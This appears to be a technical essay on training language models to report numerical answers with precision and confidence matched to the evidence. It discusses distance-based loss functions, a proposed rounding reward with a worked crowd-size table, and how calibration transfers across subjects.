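Ordinary training treats numbers as unrelated symbols. If the next number in the training text is 42, the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to 42. The penalty is the same whether the remaining probability went to 41 or to 90.

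Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, add a second penalty that depends on distance. If a model puts all its probability on a number that is d away from the right one, the main part of this penalty is

2 − 2e^(−d²/8)

with the researchers' usual setting. That comes to 0.24 for 41 and 2.00 for 90. Another part of the penalty discourages sharp differences between the errors for neighbouring numbers. On arithmetic, word problems, clock reading and questions about charts, the method improved accuracy over ordinary training and earlier losses for numbers. The models had between 0.5 and 11 billion parameters.

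The penalty compares tokens, so it works as described only if the model reads "42" as a single token. Many models read each digit separately. For those models, writing 3 instead of 4 in the tens place draws the same penalty whether the full number would have been 39 or 31.

The method also does not train a model to round, because the added penalty is zero only when all the probability is on the exact number. The penalty applies only where the next token in the training text is a number, so it does not affect the choice between a percent sign and a decimal point after "37".

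Some losses give partial credit for nearby numbers, but they give the same credit whether the evidence is strong or weak. One method that Zuo and colleagues used for comparison replaces the single right digit in the training target with a small bell curve. For a digit in the middle of the scale, the target is about 79% for the right digit and 11% for each neighbour. A model that matched this target perfectly would write the wrong digit about one time in five under ordinary sampling, even when the evidence was enough to determine the number.

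*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) describes a reward that falls as the numerical error grows. During training, a second network called a critic learns to predict the reward, and its prediction then serves as a measure of confidence. The reward is almost the same for 37 and 37.4, but software could use the critic's prediction to select which figures to round.

### A reward for the right number of digits

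A developer could reward suitable rounding directly by treating the last stated digit as a claim about the size of the error. Let s be the size of that digit's place, which is 1 for "12,437" and 1,000 for "about 12,000". An answer that misses the true value by e loses

ln s + e/s

points. The first term penalizes coarse answers, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated precision. If a model's average error is m, the average loss is ln s + m/s, which is lowest when s equals m. The model therefore does best by stopping near the place where its errors begin.

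Suppose a model's best estimate of a crowd is 12,437. With weak evidence, such as a photograph, the standard uncertainty is 3,000. With better evidence, such as a partial count, it is 300. With strong evidence, such as a complete ticket record, the figure is exact. The table shows the average number of points each answer loses if errors follow a bell curve:

| Answer | Uncertainty of 3,000 | Uncertainty of 300 | Exact record |
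| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,437 | 2,394 | 239 | 0 |
| About 12,400 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| About 12,000 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| About 10,000 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With weak evidence, "about 12,000" loses the fewest points, and "12,437" is by far the worst answer. With the ticket record, "12,437" loses no points. In both cases, the best answer follows the usual rule of rounding to the place where the uncertainty begins.

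This reward is only a sketch and would need adjusting in practice. The loss of 2,394 would dominate the training, so a developer would want to limit the loss for any one answer. A limit of 20 leaves the best answer in each column unchanged. But an answer rounded to the nearest billion loses 20.7 points for its rounding alone, which already exceeds the limit, so the model would lose nothing more by adding digits. The limit would therefore have to rise with the size of the quantity. The marker would also need to recognize phrases such as "exactly 12,000", or it would penalize a full count that happened to be round.

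The training questions matter as much as the formula, because if every question came with a ticket record, the model would learn to always give every digit. A developer could follow Damani and colleagues and remove the record from some prompts, so that the model had to check whether it had the evidence.

### The costs of hedging and rounding

Even a well-designed reward for matching precision to evidence competes with other rewards in post-training. Developers often reward answers that people prefer, and several experiments have found that people prefer or trust exact numbers. If raters don't know the true size of a crowd, they may well choose "12,437" over "about 12,000" and undo the training. Showing raters the evidence behind each answer might help. The preference may also be weaker for large numbers, since most people in Nguyen and colleagues' survey were happy with two or three leading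 digits.

A model might also learn to hedge everything. A proper scoring rule discourages this because it penalizes too little confidence as well as too much. In the crowd example, a model with the ticket record loses 7.3 points by writing "about 12,000". Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that is 99% likely to be right loses 0.24 points on average by stating 50% confidence.

Some rewards penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which can make a model less accurate. Tan and colleagues tested one that strongly favors underconfidence. In theory, it gives a model no reason to answer wrongly, but on one set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B trained with it got 33% of the easy problems right, compared with 53% when trained on correctness alone. The reward did little harm on the other three sets, so the cause is unclear.

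Rounding can also discard real information. Friedman and co-authors reported in 2018 that rounding skilled forecasters' probabilities into coarse categories made them less accurate. If a forecaster's probabilities are right on average, rounding them to steps of size δ adds an average of about δ²/12 to the Brier score, or about 0.0008 for steps of 10 percentage points and 0.009 for three equal categories. Losses at the extremes can be larger than this average. A forecast of 4% becomes 0% when rounded to the nearest 10%, which removes the information that someone deciding whether to buy insurance most needs.

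The best AI forecasters are now nearly as good as professionals, so heavy rounding would probably discard information from them too, and lighter rounding is safer. Tan and colleagues proved that, under suitable rewards, a model limited to a fixed list of confidence values does best by choosing one of the two nearest its true probability. If the model always chose the nearest value, steps of 5 percentage points would worsen its expected Brier score by at most about 0.0006.

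Training a model to round its answers could also lead it to round too early in a calculation. In the estimate of musical scores sold to choir singers, rounding the share of buyers from 14% to 10% before multiplying would lower the result by 29%. Training should therefore reward rounding only in the final answer.

### Whether the training carries over to new subjects

Calibration training carries over only partly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues' model had about half the calibration gap of the untrained model on the six other tests, which included mathematics, science and general knowledge. Its gap on those tests was still much larger than on the kind of question used in its training.

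The researchers suggest that reasoning about uncertainty in words may have helped the model apply the skill elsewhere. Before training one version on mathematics, they fine-tuned it on 500 examples of such reasoning. This gave the best calibration on other subjects but markedly lowered accuracy on them, possibly because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

The hedging that Eikema and colleagues trained carried over better, scoring almost as well on two new question sets as on the original. But this was an easier test, because all three sets contain short questions about general knowledge. They also compared hedges with the model's own consistency, which the model may be able to judge on any subject, while Damani and colleagues compared confidence with whether the answers were right.

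A model trained to hedge in words or to state its confidence might not also write fewer digits. One reason for doubt is that when Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened the internal activity behind cautious words in a small model, its numerical confidence ratings hardly changed. To test this directly, researchers could train a model with one of these methods, ask it for quantities on subjects it hadn't practised, and compare how many digits it writes with how large its errors are.
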